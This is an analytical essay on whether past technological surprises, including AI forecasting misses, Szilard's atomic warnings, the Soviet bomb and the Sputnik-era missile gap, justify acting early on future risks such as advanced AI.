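# Past technological surprises as an argument for acting early on future risks

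## The argument from past surprise and what it has to show

The argument from past surprise is that earlier capabilities arrived sooner than experts expected, so precautions against the next one should begin now. People have made this argument about nuclear weapons, missiles and the computers that may one day break today's encryption. Its most prominent use today concerns artificial intelligence (AI), particularly artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do more or less any intellectual task a person can.

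The argument from past surprise is attractive partly because it seems to justify acting early without settling when a technology will arrive. Specialists often disagree about that by decades. If their forecasts have generally been too late, a planner can allow for an earlier arrival without mastering the physics or the computer science. Critics answer that other technologies came late or never came, and that some urgent campaigns targeted dangers that turned out to be small.

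For this argument, a *surprise* is an outcome that a stated forecast gave a low probability. Someone must have recorded a number or a date beforehand, because almost any outcome astonishes someone. A technology can surprise forecasters by arriving late as well as early, and specialists may have expected for years a development that amazes the public.

### How its advocates put it

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has made the argument more fully than most. He and his colleague Nate Soares wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book on the dangers of AI that far exceeds human ability. In its online supplement, under the heading *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, they decline to give a date. They compare themselves to the physicist Leo Szilard, who warned the United States about nuclear weapons in 1939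 but could not have said that the first would be ready in six years. "Experts keep being surprised by how fast AI progress happens," they write, and they argue that not knowing the date is different from knowing that it is far off. They conclude that "humanity should react soon".

They support this with two kinds of evidence. People with outstanding forecasting records gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it won gold in July 2025, which was clearly a surprise. The second, a public forecast for general AI that moved from 2049 to 2033 in two years, is weaker because forecasters changed their minds before any outcome had shown either date to be wrong.

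Yudkowsky's longer treatment is his 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. The title comes from an experiment, published in 1968, in which Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling out a questionnaire. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time, compared with 10% for those seated with two actors feigning calm. Of eight groups of three students, five did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. Yudkowsky argues that nobody wants to look frightened, and everyone takes the others' calm as evidence of safety. In his view, a fire alarm makes it socially acceptable to leave, even though it is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door. He predicts that nothing short of a working AGI will make concern about AI acceptable in the same way.

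Yudkowsky argues that experts foresee so little because a breakthrough arrives when the best-informed team in the world is ready, while most people who offer dates have roughly average knowledge of the field. They also judge the remaining distance by how hard the work feels with current tools, and those tools improve. He recalls a conference panel whose members mostly agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them for the least impressive feat that they were very confident nobody would achieve within two years. After a silence, he got two tentative answers, one of them a robot that puts away the dishes without breaking any. This is his own account of one panel, but the question is a good one because it asks for a forecast that can soon be proved wrong.

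### From a surprise to a precaution

Spelled out, the reasoning has five steps.

1. Forecasts of this technology erred.
2. They erred mostly in one direction, putting the date too late.
3. The error will carry over to the next capability.
4. That capability is dangerous.
5. A measure available now would help, and it costs less than waiting.

How firmly these steps can hold together depends on whether the argument is deductively valid or only inductively strong. In a *deductively valid* argument, nobody can accept the premises and consistently deny the conclusion. For example, if every number 12 bus stops at the hospital, and the next bus is a number 12, then the next bus will stop at the hospital. An argument with *inductive strength* makes its conclusion more probable but doesn't guarantee it. A commuter who has seen the 8.15 leave early nine mornings in a row has this kind of reason to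 think it will leave early tomorrow. Learning that a new driver starts tomorrow could weaken her argument, even though all nine observations would still be true.

The inference from past surprises to the next one is inductive. An advocate could make it deductively valid by adding the premise that forecasters always expect new technologies to arrive later than they do, but a single technology that failed to arrive by its forecast date would refute that premise. The strength of the inductive version depends on the record of past forecasts.

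A surprise shows that a forecast gave a low probability to something that happened, but it does not by itself show that the forecaster is bad. Suppose a panel is perfectly calibrated, so that events to which it gives 2% happen 2% of the time. If it issues fifty independent 2% forecasts, the chance that at least one of the events occurs is 1 − 0.98<sup>50</sup>, about 64%. Judging the panel therefore requires looking at all fifty forecasts, not just any whose event happened.

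A *base rate* is how often something happened in a defined set of comparable past cases, called the *reference class*. The rate depends on which class is chosen. A commuter who sees three early departures in twenty mornings gets a base rate of 15%, but she might get 0% or 50% if she counts only Mondays. The choice is much harder for technology. One class could contain flight and nuclear fission, while another could contain everything engineers have promised since 1900, which includes many more disappointments.

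Some cases are also more likely than others to be recorded. Writers retell the story of Wilbur Wright saying powered flight was fifty years off, two years before he flew, but nobody tells stories about a person who said "fifty years" and was right. This *selection effect* most affects the claim that forecasts err mostly in one direction. Yudkowsky concedes that people also said flight was decades away when it was.

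Even if a fair count showed that forecasts tended to put arrivals too late, one would still want a reason to think the cause of the error will persist for the next capability. Yudkowsky's point about average and leading knowledge is such a reason, and it ought to apply wherever a few teams are well ahead of the rest. But his essay also raises a difficulty for the inference, because the impressive feats that machines achieve first will tend to be those whose difficulty people had most overestimated. He argues that when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, observers learned mainly that chess was easier than they had thought. He drew a different lesson from AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go, because its methods looked more general. An early arrival may therefore reveal something about one task or about a whole field, and an observer cannot tell which from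 the date alone.

A machine won a mathematics medal sooner than forecasters expected, but this surprise has no bearing on whether a later machine will harm anyone. Yudkowsky and Soares defend the claim that one will with quite different arguments elsewhere. The value of a protective measure depends on its cost and its chance of working, and the record of forecasts affects that value only by changing our estimate of when the danger is likely to arrive.

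### Three conclusions that look alike

Advocates of early action often fail to distinguish between three conclusions they draw from past technological surprises, namely that the date a technology will arrive is more uncertain than people thought, that it is probably earlier, and that we should act now. Similarly, a commuter whose 8.15 bus keeps leaving early might conclude that the timetable is unreliable, that tomorrow's bus will probably leave before 8.15, or that she should set out ten minutes sooner.

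An example with invented numbers shows how much the first two can differ. Suppose a bell-shaped forecast is centred thirty years from now with a standard deviation of five years, so the date has about a two-in-three chance of falling within five years of the centre. Suppose also that protection takes twenty years to put in place. This is its *lead time*, counted back from the date on which people need the protection.

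| Forecast | Arrives within 20 years | Still absent after 40 years |
|---|---|---|
| Centre 30 years, standard deviation 5 | 2% | 2% |
| Same centre, standard deviation 10 | 16% | 16% |
| Centre 25 years, standard deviation 5 | 16% | 0.1% |

Doubling the uncertainty and moving the date five years earlier have the same effect on the chance of being caught unprepared. But doubling the uncertainty also leaves a 16% chance that the measure will stand idle for decades (last column), which is a serious objection unless the measure is cheap to maintain. Greater uncertainty can therefore be reason enough to begin something slow and inexpensive, but a costly measure needs better evidence that the date is near.

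Yudkowsky's essay argues for uncertainty about when breakthroughs will come. He says explicitly that a forecast of "fifty years" is not a sign that a breakthrough is two years away. People say "fifty years" when they can't see how to do something, and that feels the same whether the breakthrough is two years away or fifty. He suspects that the best forecasters of the past said it could come tomorrow or in decades, and kept saying so until it came. This argument is stronger than the five-step version because it doesn't need the claim that forecasting errors tend to run in one direction, but it also doesn't support saying that the date is close.

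In *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, the philosopher Richard Chappell (2026) shows how little historical evidence the case for acting early strictly needs. He argues that nobody can be confident that AI far beyond human ability is more than a decade away, so a reasonable person should allow at least a 1% chance of it within five years. Given the stakes, he argues, even that chance warrants urgent research and precaution. He leaves open what form the precaution should take.

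### The engine that waited a century

In a reply to Chappell, a commenter who signs as fergusq argues that fast early progress in a field is weak evidence about its later progress. Computing seemed to be moving very fast in the 1830s and 1840s. Charles Babbage had gone from a machine that made mathematical tables to the Analytical Engine, a design for a general-purpose computer with a processor, a memory and programs on punched cards. In 1843 Ada Lovelace published detailed notes on what it could do. An observer extrapolating from that decade would have expected computers soon, but the commenter dates the first general-purpose electronic computer, ENIAC, to 1945.

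The dates hold up well enough. Babbage conceived the engine in 1834, and nobody ever built it at full scale. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Modern History of Computing*, Konrad Zuse had a working general-purpose machine in Berlin in 1941, which shortens the wait to 107 years. The reasons for the wait are less clear. The British government declined to give Babbage more money, as Scientific American's *The Origin of Computing* recounts, and scholars did not study his drawings until the 1970s. ENIAC's builders, by contrast, worked for an army that urgently wanted artillery tables, and they finished in two and a half years. The commenter accepts that computers might have come much sooner with the right resources and people. The case is therefore evidence against predicting a date from a burst of early progress, but weaker evidence about a field with ample money. Like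 the Wright brothers example, it is also a single case picked by someone with a point to make.

Chappell replied that Lovelace and her contemporaries should have thought continued rapid progress more likely in their decade than in most others, but that this is compatible with odds of about 99% that they would soon hit a hurdle. The commenter agreed that they should have allowed a credible chance of continued rapid progress. So the century's delay defeats the claim that the date is probably early, but not the claim that it is uncertain. Lovelace herself had warned that people first "overrate what we find to be already interesting or remarkable" and then undervalue it in reaction.

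### Why "act now" needs more

A *false alarm* is a warning that led people to act against a danger that later evidence showed to be absent or far smaller than they feared. A *missed warning* is a sound warning on which nobody acted in time. Yudkowsky remarks that he cannot remember leaving a building for an alarm when there was a real fire, but he still thinks people should leave. That is sensible because leaving takes only a few minutes. If each evacuation cost the occupants a month's wages, the same run of false alarms would be a good reason to change the rule of always leaving.

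The case against waiting rests on lead time. Yudkowsky borrows an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which astronomers know that aliens will land in thirty years and people start thinking about it today. Anyone who proposes waiting should at least be able to produce a schedule of what would start when. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* lists, among the conditions for a useful warning, that it come early enough for people to react. In *Will there be warning shots?*, also part of their book's supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares add that a warning helps only those who have prepared. Their example is laboratory research that makes viruses more dangerous. Some biosecurity experts feared an accident before COVID-19, and researchers still dispute whether one caused it. In August 2025 such research continued largely unrestricted around the world. A very large shock had not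 led to a policy that many had already proposed, though the dispute over the pandemic's origin means this is not a proven missed warning.

Katja Grace (2021), who studies forecasts of AI, disputes the idea that people wait for an unmistakable signal before acting on a danger. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, a fire alarm rang as well, and the participant surrounded by actors stayed put. She argues that societies mostly respond to danger as evidence accumulates and a few people risk embarrassment. Several countries banned chemicals that destroy the ozone layer after a 1976 report from the US National Academy of Sciences found strong evidence of the damage. A smaller group of worried people had been investigating before that. Grace accepts that fear of looking foolish slows everyone down. But in her view, someone whose best guess was to do nothing about AGI should not "jump into action"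 on learning that no unmistakable signal will come. They should keep reading the evidence and correct for the bias towards calm.

Her objection seems right about the logic. The absence of a future signal removes one excuse for delay but doesn't justify any particular measure. Yudkowsky offers a test that partly answers her. He asks whether acting would feel easy if everybody agreed on a 50% chance of AGI within some number of years and on the proper policy at those odds. If it would, the present reluctance comes from what others might think, and more evidence about the date will not remove it. The test works only for someone who can already name that policy.

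## Atomic energy, 1933 to 1945: the warning that came true

Leo Szilard, the Hungarian physicist to whom Yudkowsky and Soares compare themselves, wanted a specific policy, which was that physicists should keep dangerous results about the atom among themselves. He left Berlin in 1933, weeks after Hitler took power, and began to act on that view eleven years before the first atomic bomb. The bomb confirmed much of what he foresaw, but it is less clear that his early actions did much good.

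### What Rutherford ruled out

On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the discoverer of the atomic nucleus, spoke in Leicester to the British Association for the Advancement of Science. Physicists had recently learned to break up light atoms by firing protons at them with an accelerator. *The Times* reported Rutherford as saying that anyone who looked for a source of power in this process "was talking moonshine".

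Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011), a physics blog post, explains that Rutherford was right about the method he was discussing. Protons and nuclei are both positively charged and repel each other, so nearly all the protons in a beam miss. One that hits may release more energy than it carried, but the accelerator has used far more energy on the others. One version of his remark limits it to "the means at present at our disposal".

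He seems to have said broader things as well. His biographer A. S. Eve quotes him as believing that people were "not likely ever" to control atomic energy to any commercial purpose. In a recollection recorded for Web of Stories, Edward Teller, another Hungarian physicist, described a lecture in which Rutherford spent over twenty minutes calling believers in nuclear energy fools. Rutherford's claim about proton beams was sound, but his broader claim turned out to be wrong.

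Rutherford may not have believed the broader claim himself. The historian John Jenkin, whom the blog post quotes, argues that Rutherford knew neutrons might release the energy and adopted "a quite deliberate policy to disguise and postpone" the prospect of a terrible new weapon. Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* also reports his fear that people might unleash the energy before they had learned to live in peace. Jenkin's thesis is hard to test, because Rutherford would have said much the same in public whether or not he had these fears. If Jenkin is right, this famous example of a failed forecast did not reflect what Rutherford believed.

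### A chain reaction without an element

Szilard read about the talk in the London newspapers, and it set him thinking. Szilard (1968) recalled in *Reminiscences* that an idea came to him while he was crossing Southampton Row. A neutron has no charge, so nuclei do not repel it. If some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, and there was enough of it that few neutrons escaped, each reaction would cause two more, and the process would continue without an accelerator. Eighty doublings from a single neutron give 2<sup>80</sup>, or about 1.2 × 10<sup>24</sup>, which is roughly the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium.

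Neither Szilard nor anyone else knew of an element that could sustain a chain reaction. He suspected beryllium because its published mass suggested that its nucleus should be unstable, but that inference relied on an incorrect figure for the mass of helium. He applied for a British patent on the chain reaction anyway, in the spring of 1934. He had read H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free*, in which atomic bombs destroy the world's major cities, and he assigned the patent to the Admiralty because that was the only way to keep it secret.

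Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, examined Szilard's patent line by line on his blog, Restricted Data. Most of it describes a device that would not have worked. In the main scheme, carbon absorbs a bound pair of neutrons and emits a single neutron, which beryllium absorbs to emit another pair. Each reaction leads to only one more, so the output never grows. Szilard also suggested that beryllium might emit two separate neutrons for each one it absorbed, which would give the doubling he wanted, but that reaction uses up energy. He mentioned uranium and thorium in a draft passage that he later removed, but even there he did not foresee that their nuclei would split. Wellerstein thinks a reader in 1934 could reasonably have dismissed the idea.

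The physicist Patrick Blackett told Szilard that he would have "no luck with such fantastic ideas in England", and the chemist Chaim Weizmann could not raise the £2,000 Szilard wanted to test the elements one by one. In *Scientists with a secret*, the historian Spencer Weart quotes a letter from this period in which Szilard predicted that action would seem premature to many people "until it will be too late to take any action".

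Szilard eventually lost faith in the idea himself. After disappointing experiments on indium, he wrote to the Admiralty on 21 December 1938 to withdraw the patent because he could not make the process work. That same month in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that neutrons make uranium nuclei break in two (nuclear fission). Szilard heard the news in January and reinstated his patent by telegram on the 26th.

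Szilard, who had thought hardest about a chain reaction, gave up on it in December 1938, the month of the discovery of fission, which made it possible. This fits Yudkowsky's point about breakthroughs that feel far off. But it does not show that the physicists who ignored Szilard had forecast badly. Before that month, nobody had any evidence for the phenomenon a chain reaction depended on, so a low probability was a fair judgement.

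### Fermi's ten per cent

For fission to produce a chain reaction, each splitting nucleus must release, on average, more than one neutron that goes on to split another nucleus. In January 1939 Szilard was in New York, where Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, was already investigating whether this happened. Szilard asked Fermi's colleague Isidor Rabi to tell Fermi that such work should stay secret, and Fermi replied, "Nuts!"

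When Leo Szilard and Isidor Rabi asked Enrico Fermi why he had dismissed Szilard's warning about a nuclear chain reaction, Fermi said there was only a "remote possibility" of one. Rabi asked what he meant by remote, and Fermi said ten per cent. Rabi answered that ten per cent is not remote "if it means that we may die of it".

The figure comes from tapes that Szilard recorded some twenty years later, after Fermi had died, so it is one side's memory of an argument. Fermi certainly had doubts, though. According to one account that Weart repeats, he estimated how large a hole a kilogram of uranium would make in Manhattan, then decided that such an explosion would never happen.

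Fermi's ten per cent estimate for a chain reaction was not obviously a mistake, since it was a single forecast made before anyone had measured the neutrons released by fission. Rabi accepted the number and still thought it called for precautions, without claiming that physicists tended to predict advances too late. Szilard later said that both he and Fermi wanted to be conservative, which to Fermi meant playing down the possibility and to Szilard meant assuming the worst and preparing for it.

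Szilard borrowed $2,000 to rent a gram of radium, and on 3 March he and Walter Zinn detected neutrons from fission. Fermi's group found them too. The Columbia physicists estimated about two neutrons per fission, which made a chain reaction look barely possible. The true figure is about 2.5.

### The attempt to keep fission secret

Szilard had already written on 2 February to Frédéric Joliot in Paris, whose team he thought likely to make the same measurement. He suggested that physicists might need to hold back their results, and he promised to cable if the Americans agreed on anything. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot about other matters without mentioning secrecy. No cable came for weeks, so Joliot and his colleagues Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski went ahead. In March they announced in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons.

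Germany invaded what remained of Czechoslovakia on 15 March. The Columbia physicists had just sent their own papers to the *Physical Review*, and Szilard and Teller now pressed Fermi to delay them. Fermi thought publication was basic to scientific morality, but he agreed to go along with the majority. Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf then cabled Paris with a more careful plan. Authors would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who had been first, but the journals would not print them until it was safe. In the meantime, laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Blackett and another leading British physicist, John Cockcroft, offered support. Niels Bohr doubted that secrecy could work but agreed to try it.

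Joliot's team answered in early April that the proposal was "very reasonable but comes too late", and the next day he confirmed that he would publish. Weart reconstructs his reasons from papers and interviews. Joliot believed in open science, and the plan seemed to come from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. If others published first, his team might lose the credit and the money for developing nuclear power. An American news agency had also wrongly implied that a Washington laboratory had beaten them to the discovery. Like Fermi and Bohr, he also doubted that manuscripts passing between four countries would stay out of Germany.

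On 22 April *Nature* printed the French estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The estimate was too high, but it convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real prospect. Scientists in Britain and Germany went to their governments, and Soviet scientists may have done so for the same reason. Official research programmes followed. Weart judged that the scheme came "within an inch of success" and then "failed disastrously".

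Joliot was hardly being reckless. The French thought an atomic bomb was many years off, if anyone ever built one, and Weart says they were entirely right about the kind of bomb people then had in mind, which needed tons of natural uranium. Nobody had yet made plutonium or seriously considered separating out the rare isotope uranium-235. The French forecast failed because later designs used these two materials instead.

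A second attempt at secrecy in 1940 went better. Szilard held back his paper on how to build a reactor. He also persuaded Louis Turner at Princeton to delay a paper that described the easiest route to a bomb, which Turner had not realised it did. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish his measurement of how few neutrons carbon absorbs, but he kept it secret at the request of George Pegram, the head of his department. The measurement mattered because a reactor needs a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. German physicists made their own measurement, wrongly concluded that carbon would not work, and turned to the rare isotope deuterium, of which they never had enough. By the middle of the year Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, had persuaded American journals to submit papers on fission to a committee of physicists, and publication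 of sensitive work stopped without any government order.

### The Einstein letter and the bomb

In July 1939 Szilard calculated that uranium and graphite would probably sustain a chain reaction. He worried that Germany would buy up uranium from the Belgian Congo, so he and another Hungarian physicist, Eugene Wigner, went to see Albert Einstein, who knew the Belgian queen. The visit led to a letter to President Franklin Roosevelt, dated 2 August, which Einstein signed.

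Physics World's *Leo Szilard* repeats the usual account, in which the letter eventually led to the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the bomb. Wellerstein disagrees. In *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, he told Grace in 2014 that Roosevelt responded by setting up a small committee to coordinate research, and that another part of the government would probably have set up something similar anyway. The committee promised $6,000, mostly for graphite. By Szilard's account, nobody in the United States ran any experiments on a chain reaction in natural uranium between the end of June 1939 and the spring of 1940.

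The decisive push came from Britain. In March 1940 two refugee physicists, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, wrote a six-page memorandum on how to make a bomb, when, according to *Crucial?* (Lee 2022), people assumed such a weapon was well beyond what was possible. In 1941 a British committee reported that the United States might not find a bomb very hard to build. The chairman of the American committee failed to pass the report on. A British envoy came to find out what had happened to it and convinced Vannevar Bush, who ran wartime research for the government. Bush took control of the work, and in late 1942 it became a project to produce bombs.

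On 2 December 1942 the first reactor sustained a chain reaction in Chicago. Szilard had helped to design its uranium lattice and to trace a harmful impurity, boron, in the graphite, according to the Nuclear Museum. At about that time, Bush forecast that bomb production would start around the end of 1944 or the beginning of 1945, at a cost of $400 million. The first bomb was ready in mid-July 1945, and the project cost $2 billion. Once the physics was clear, the best-placed forecaster predicted a date about half a year too early. Wellerstein adds that this accuracy was partly luck, since the project did not go quite as Bush had planned.

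In August 1945 the United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

### What acting early achieved

The early warnings about atomic weapons involved two predictions. The first was that a chain reaction was possible and would make enormously powerful bombs. Szilard correctly predicted this years before his colleagues, and the weapon arrived sooner than Fermi, Bohr or Joliot thought likely. The second was that Germany might build the bomb first. This fear was reasonable, because Germany's physicists were among the best in the world and had begun an official programme in 1939. But after Germany's defeat it became clear that its programme had been years from a weapon, as Preston (2017) notes in a history of the decision to use the bomb.

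Szilard's precautions are hard to judge. Katja Grace examined them in a case study for MIRI, and MIRI's *New report* (2015) lists her conclusions. The patent neither kept the idea secret nor interested the military, and she found it unclear which Szilard had intended. Wellerstein thinks he wanted official attention, though Szilard said he wanted secrecy. The secrecy campaign probably slowed the German project in expectation, but this may have mattered little because that project fell far behind for other reasons. The letter alerted Roosevelt, but the committee that followed does not seem to have caused the later acceleration of US work.

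Fear of a German bomb also helped to create the weapon. American leaders funded the Manhattan Project to build a bomb before Germany did, then used it against Japan, which they knew could not build one. Szilard organised a petition against that use in 1945. If Wellerstein is right that the Einstein letter barely changed the timetable, it would be unfair to blame Szilard for the bomb because of the letter, but the letter also cannot be called a triumph of foresight.

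Acting earlier might even have made things worse, because research meant as preparation can also speed up the danger. According to Physics World, Szilard was later glad that he had not pursued the chain reaction in Britain, since the work might have helped Germany get the bomb before Britain or the United States. If Weizmann had found the £2,000, a search through the elements might have reached uranium years before the war, when physicists published their results openly.

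The secrecy campaign is the best candidate for a useful precaution. It took little effort and only weeks to arrange, and it could start once fission gave people a concrete reason for it. The first bomb came only about six and a half years after the discovery of fission, so any protection that took longer to prepare would have had to begin when even Szilard's own evidence was poor. Secrecy also looked like a *reversible measure*, a precaution that people can relax with little loss if the danger does not appear, but it proved less reversible than its founders expected. Wellerstein told Grace that even the military planners thought most of it would end shortly after the war, but it became permanent.

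On balance, the case supports taking a small probability of a terrible weapon seriously, as Rabi did. It is much weaker evidence that early action works, because the action that most clearly affected events, the Manhattan Project, produced the bombs. It is also an unusually favourable case. AI Impacts' *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020) scored Szilard above every other example it considered, and in a comment on JonahS's *Can we know what to do about AI?* (2013), the researcher Carl Shulman pointed out that many such cases are famous because they proved prescient.

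### The Soviet bomb of August 1949

Before the war ended, Szilard and other scientists in Chicago had begun to worry about what would come after it. CERN Courier recounts that they tried to tell policy makers that the United States could not keep the underlying ideas secret and that many nations would be able to build bombs if they could get the material. In June 1945 a committee of these scientists under James Franck estimated that Soviet physicists would need "a few years" to catch up. Bush and his colleague James Conant had told the Secretary of War in 1944 that a country with good scientific resources could do so in three or four years. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, thought it might take as long as twenty.

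In July 1949, American intelligence analysts gave mid-1950 as the earliest possible date for a Soviet bomb and mid-1953 as the most probable. The Soviet Union tested one on 29 August 1949. The Central Intelligence Agency repeated the old dates in a paper of 20 September, after American aircraft had collected radioactive debris from the explosion. This is a much clearer case of surprise than Rutherford's dismissal of atomic energy as "moonshine", because the analysts had written down a range of dates and the test came before the earliest of them.

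Espionage partly explains why the Soviet Union had a bomb sooner than American analysts predicted. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who worked on the American bomb, gave Soviet agents a detailed description of the plutonium weapon, and the device tested in August 1949 was close to a copy of the one that destroyed Nagasaki. Historians commonly estimate that the espionage saved a year or two. Stalin also put his security chief, Lavrenty Beria, in charge of a crash programme within weeks of Hiroshima and gave it priority for labour and materials. The analysts had based their forecasts partly on how much uranium ore they believed the Soviet Union could obtain, and it found more than they expected, in Central Asia and in the parts of Europe it occupied. Soviet physicists also knew that a bomb would work, which nobody had known in 1942.

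The Soviet test in 1949 did not shock the people who had thought most carefully about the question. Bush and the Chicago scientists had expected a Soviet bomb roughly four years after Hiroshima. Bush had also warned President Truman in September 1945 that secrecy would lead to "a secret arms race on atomic energy", and had urged him to seek international control instead. Advocates can present the test as a huge surprise by quoting Groves or as a correct forecast by quoting Bush. When officials in Washington began to estimate the number of Soviet missiles, however, they remembered that their analysts had put the date of the first Soviet bomb nearly four years too late.

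## Sputnik and the missile gap, 1957 to 1961: a surprise followed by an overestimate

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union put the first artificial satellite, Sputnik, into orbit. Less than six weeks earlier, the Soviet news agency had announced a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that can carry a nuclear warhead from one continent to another. The same type of rocket launched Sputnik. Many Americans concluded that the Soviet Union would soon have far more ICBMs than the United States, and politicians and columnists called this supposed lead the *missile gap*. In fact, the United States was ahead by 1961, and probably by 1959.

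### Who was surprised

Sputnik shocked the American press and public, but the US government had expected it. In 1955 the Soviet Union announced that it would launch a satellite during the International Geophysical Year, a joint research programme that ran from July 1957 to December 1958. In December 1955, analysts wrote in a National Intelligence Estimate, the agreed judgement of the US intelligence agencies, that the Soviet Union could orbit a simple satellite by 1958. In March 1957 they moved that date up to 1957. Allen Dulles, who directed the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), briefed President Dwight Eisenhower and his advisers several times. A member of Eisenhower's staff recalled Dulles saying that he had been worrying about a Soviet launch for three years or more.

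The analysts had said only that the Soviet Union was capable of launching a satellite, and a 1958 CIA review conceded that they had never predicted it would. Even so, nobody who read the estimates had grounds to call a 1957 launch improbable.

Eisenhower might also have launched first. In 1955 his administration chose a satellite project that would take about a year longer than the army's alternative, because it was expected to carry better instruments and was separate from military missile work. CIA officials had been warning since 1954 that the first country into space would win great prestige. Eisenhower did not think the prestige was worth a race, so although he was ready for a Soviet satellite, he was unprepared for the public's reaction.

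### From one satellite to five hundred missiles

The analysts who had expected Sputnik were still impressed by the missile programme behind it. Howard Stoertz, who worked on the CIA's estimates of Soviet missiles, described their reaction in an interview for WGBH's television history *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age*. Several ICBM tests came close together in late 1957, and the satellite's launcher turned out to be the ICBM itself. The Soviet Union had combined its satellite and missile programmes, which the United States had largely kept separate. Stoertz and his colleagues decided that the Soviet effort was bigger and more vigorous than they had thought. He recalled that they had expected the first usable Soviet ICBMs in 1959 or 1960, and now thought they might come as early as the end of 1958.

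Analysts also estimated how many missiles would follow. Stoertz reviewed this record for his superiors in 1968, in a paper included in the CIA's *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970). The largest overestimate came in December 1957, when analysts thought the Soviet Union could have 500 ICBMs sometime between mid-1960 and mid-1961. Later estimates lowered the number, gradually at first and then abruptly. The figures below come from Stoertz's review and from Bird and Bird, in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a collection of histories and documents that two retired CIA analysts edited for the fiftieth anniversary.

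| Date of the estimate | Soviet ICBMs around mid-1961 |
|---|---|
| December 1957 | up to 500 missiles, as a possibility |
| February 1960 | 140 to 200 on launchers, as the probable number |
| June 1961 | 50 to 100 on launchers |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 on launchers |
| Later analysis | 4 launchers |

In the August 1958 estimate, now public as the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles*, the analysts admitted that they had "no direct evidence" of Soviet preparations to produce and deploy ICBMs. According to a footnote, they chose the figures 100 and 500 arbitrarily, to give some measure of what Soviet industry could manage.

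The journalist Fred Kaplan traces the number to an earlier forecast, in a chapter that Bird and Bird reprint. In the mid-1950s US Air Force analysts had forecast about 500 Soviet long-range bombers, roughly the number they thought an attack on the United States would require. CIA economists then examined the aircraft's tail numbers and found that the factory was building them in batches of five, not ten. After Sputnik the analysts gave up the bomber forecast, but Air Force Intelligence kept the figure of 500 and applied it to missiles. Kaplan relied partly on interviews, so his account of what people were thinking is less certain than the footnote. If he is right, Air Force Intelligence held on to a belief about Soviet aims after the first forecast based on it had failed.

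The early estimates gave the number of missiles the Soviet Union could build, which readers easily mistook for the number it would build. When analysts switched to the probable number in early 1960, Defense Secretary Thomas Gates told Congress that there was no gap. Senator Stuart Symington, a former Secretary of the Air Force, accused the administration of adjusting the intelligence to balance the budget. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* finds a similar emphasis on the worst case in a 1999 estimate. One of that estimate's first findings was that Iran could test an ICBM able to reach the United States in the second half of the next decade, which Iran did not do.

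In his 1968 review, Stoertz put Sputnik first among the influences on the estimators. He also listed Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev's boasts, the cutback in Soviet bombers, Soviet progress with shorter-range missiles and worry about the safety of American bombers on the ground. He concluded that the estimates had contributed to the missile-gap crisis but had not caused it. Stoertz had helped write the estimates, so this conclusion was convenient for him, but the agencies did keep their numbers secret, and politicians and journalists publicly compared those numbers with American plans.

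### Why finding no missiles changed so little

From 1956 the U-2, a high-altitude spy plane, photographed parts of the Soviet Union. By February 1960 American analysts had not identified any ICBM launch sites outside the test range. According to Stoertz's review, the estimators reasoned that a lack of firm evidence of deployment did not mean there was none.

Finding nothing is stronger evidence against a large Soviet missile force when the search was more likely to find one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an analyst thinks a large force and a tiny one are equally likely, and that a search would always miss the tiny one. If the search would miss a large force 80% of the time, finding nothing lowers the chance of a large force from 50% to 44%. If it would miss a large force only 10% of the time, finding nothing lowers that chance to 9%. The analyst should take the result into account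 in both cases.

The U-2 photographs were weak evidence against a large Soviet missile force, because the planes had covered only a small part of the Soviet Union. The lack of any sign of a huge construction effort was stronger evidence. American contractors told the CIA what deploying missiles involved, and its analysts worked out that a force of the estimated size might need as many as 500,000 construction workers. Leonard Parkinson and Logan Potter, who wrote the CIA's internal history, thought the absence of any sign of this work could not be explained away.

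The United States also monitored Soviet missile tests and believed it detected almost every successful one. In late 1958 a panel of missile experts advising Dulles expected the Soviet Union to have carried out 30 to 40 ICBM tests by the following July. When the panel met again in August 1959, the total was 25. The experts no longer thought the Soviet Union was running a crash programme and forecast only ten missiles in the short term, but still thought there might be 400 to 500 by late 1962.

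Thomas Lanphier worked for Convair, which made the American Atlas ICBM. In August 1958 he learned that the CIA had counted only six Soviet ICBM tests. In Convair's experience, a missile needed at least twenty before anyone could rely on it. Lanphier saw that six tests were too few for the hundreds of missiles forecast, and he told Dulles that people in the intelligence agencies were keeping other tests from him. An investigation found no such tests. Lanphier had trusted the forecast over the observations, and the forecast was wrong. He had a commercial interest in a large Soviet threat, but Stoertz thought that he and others like him were sincere. They believed Sputnik had shown that the Soviet Union was ahead, and assumed it would keep the same lead.

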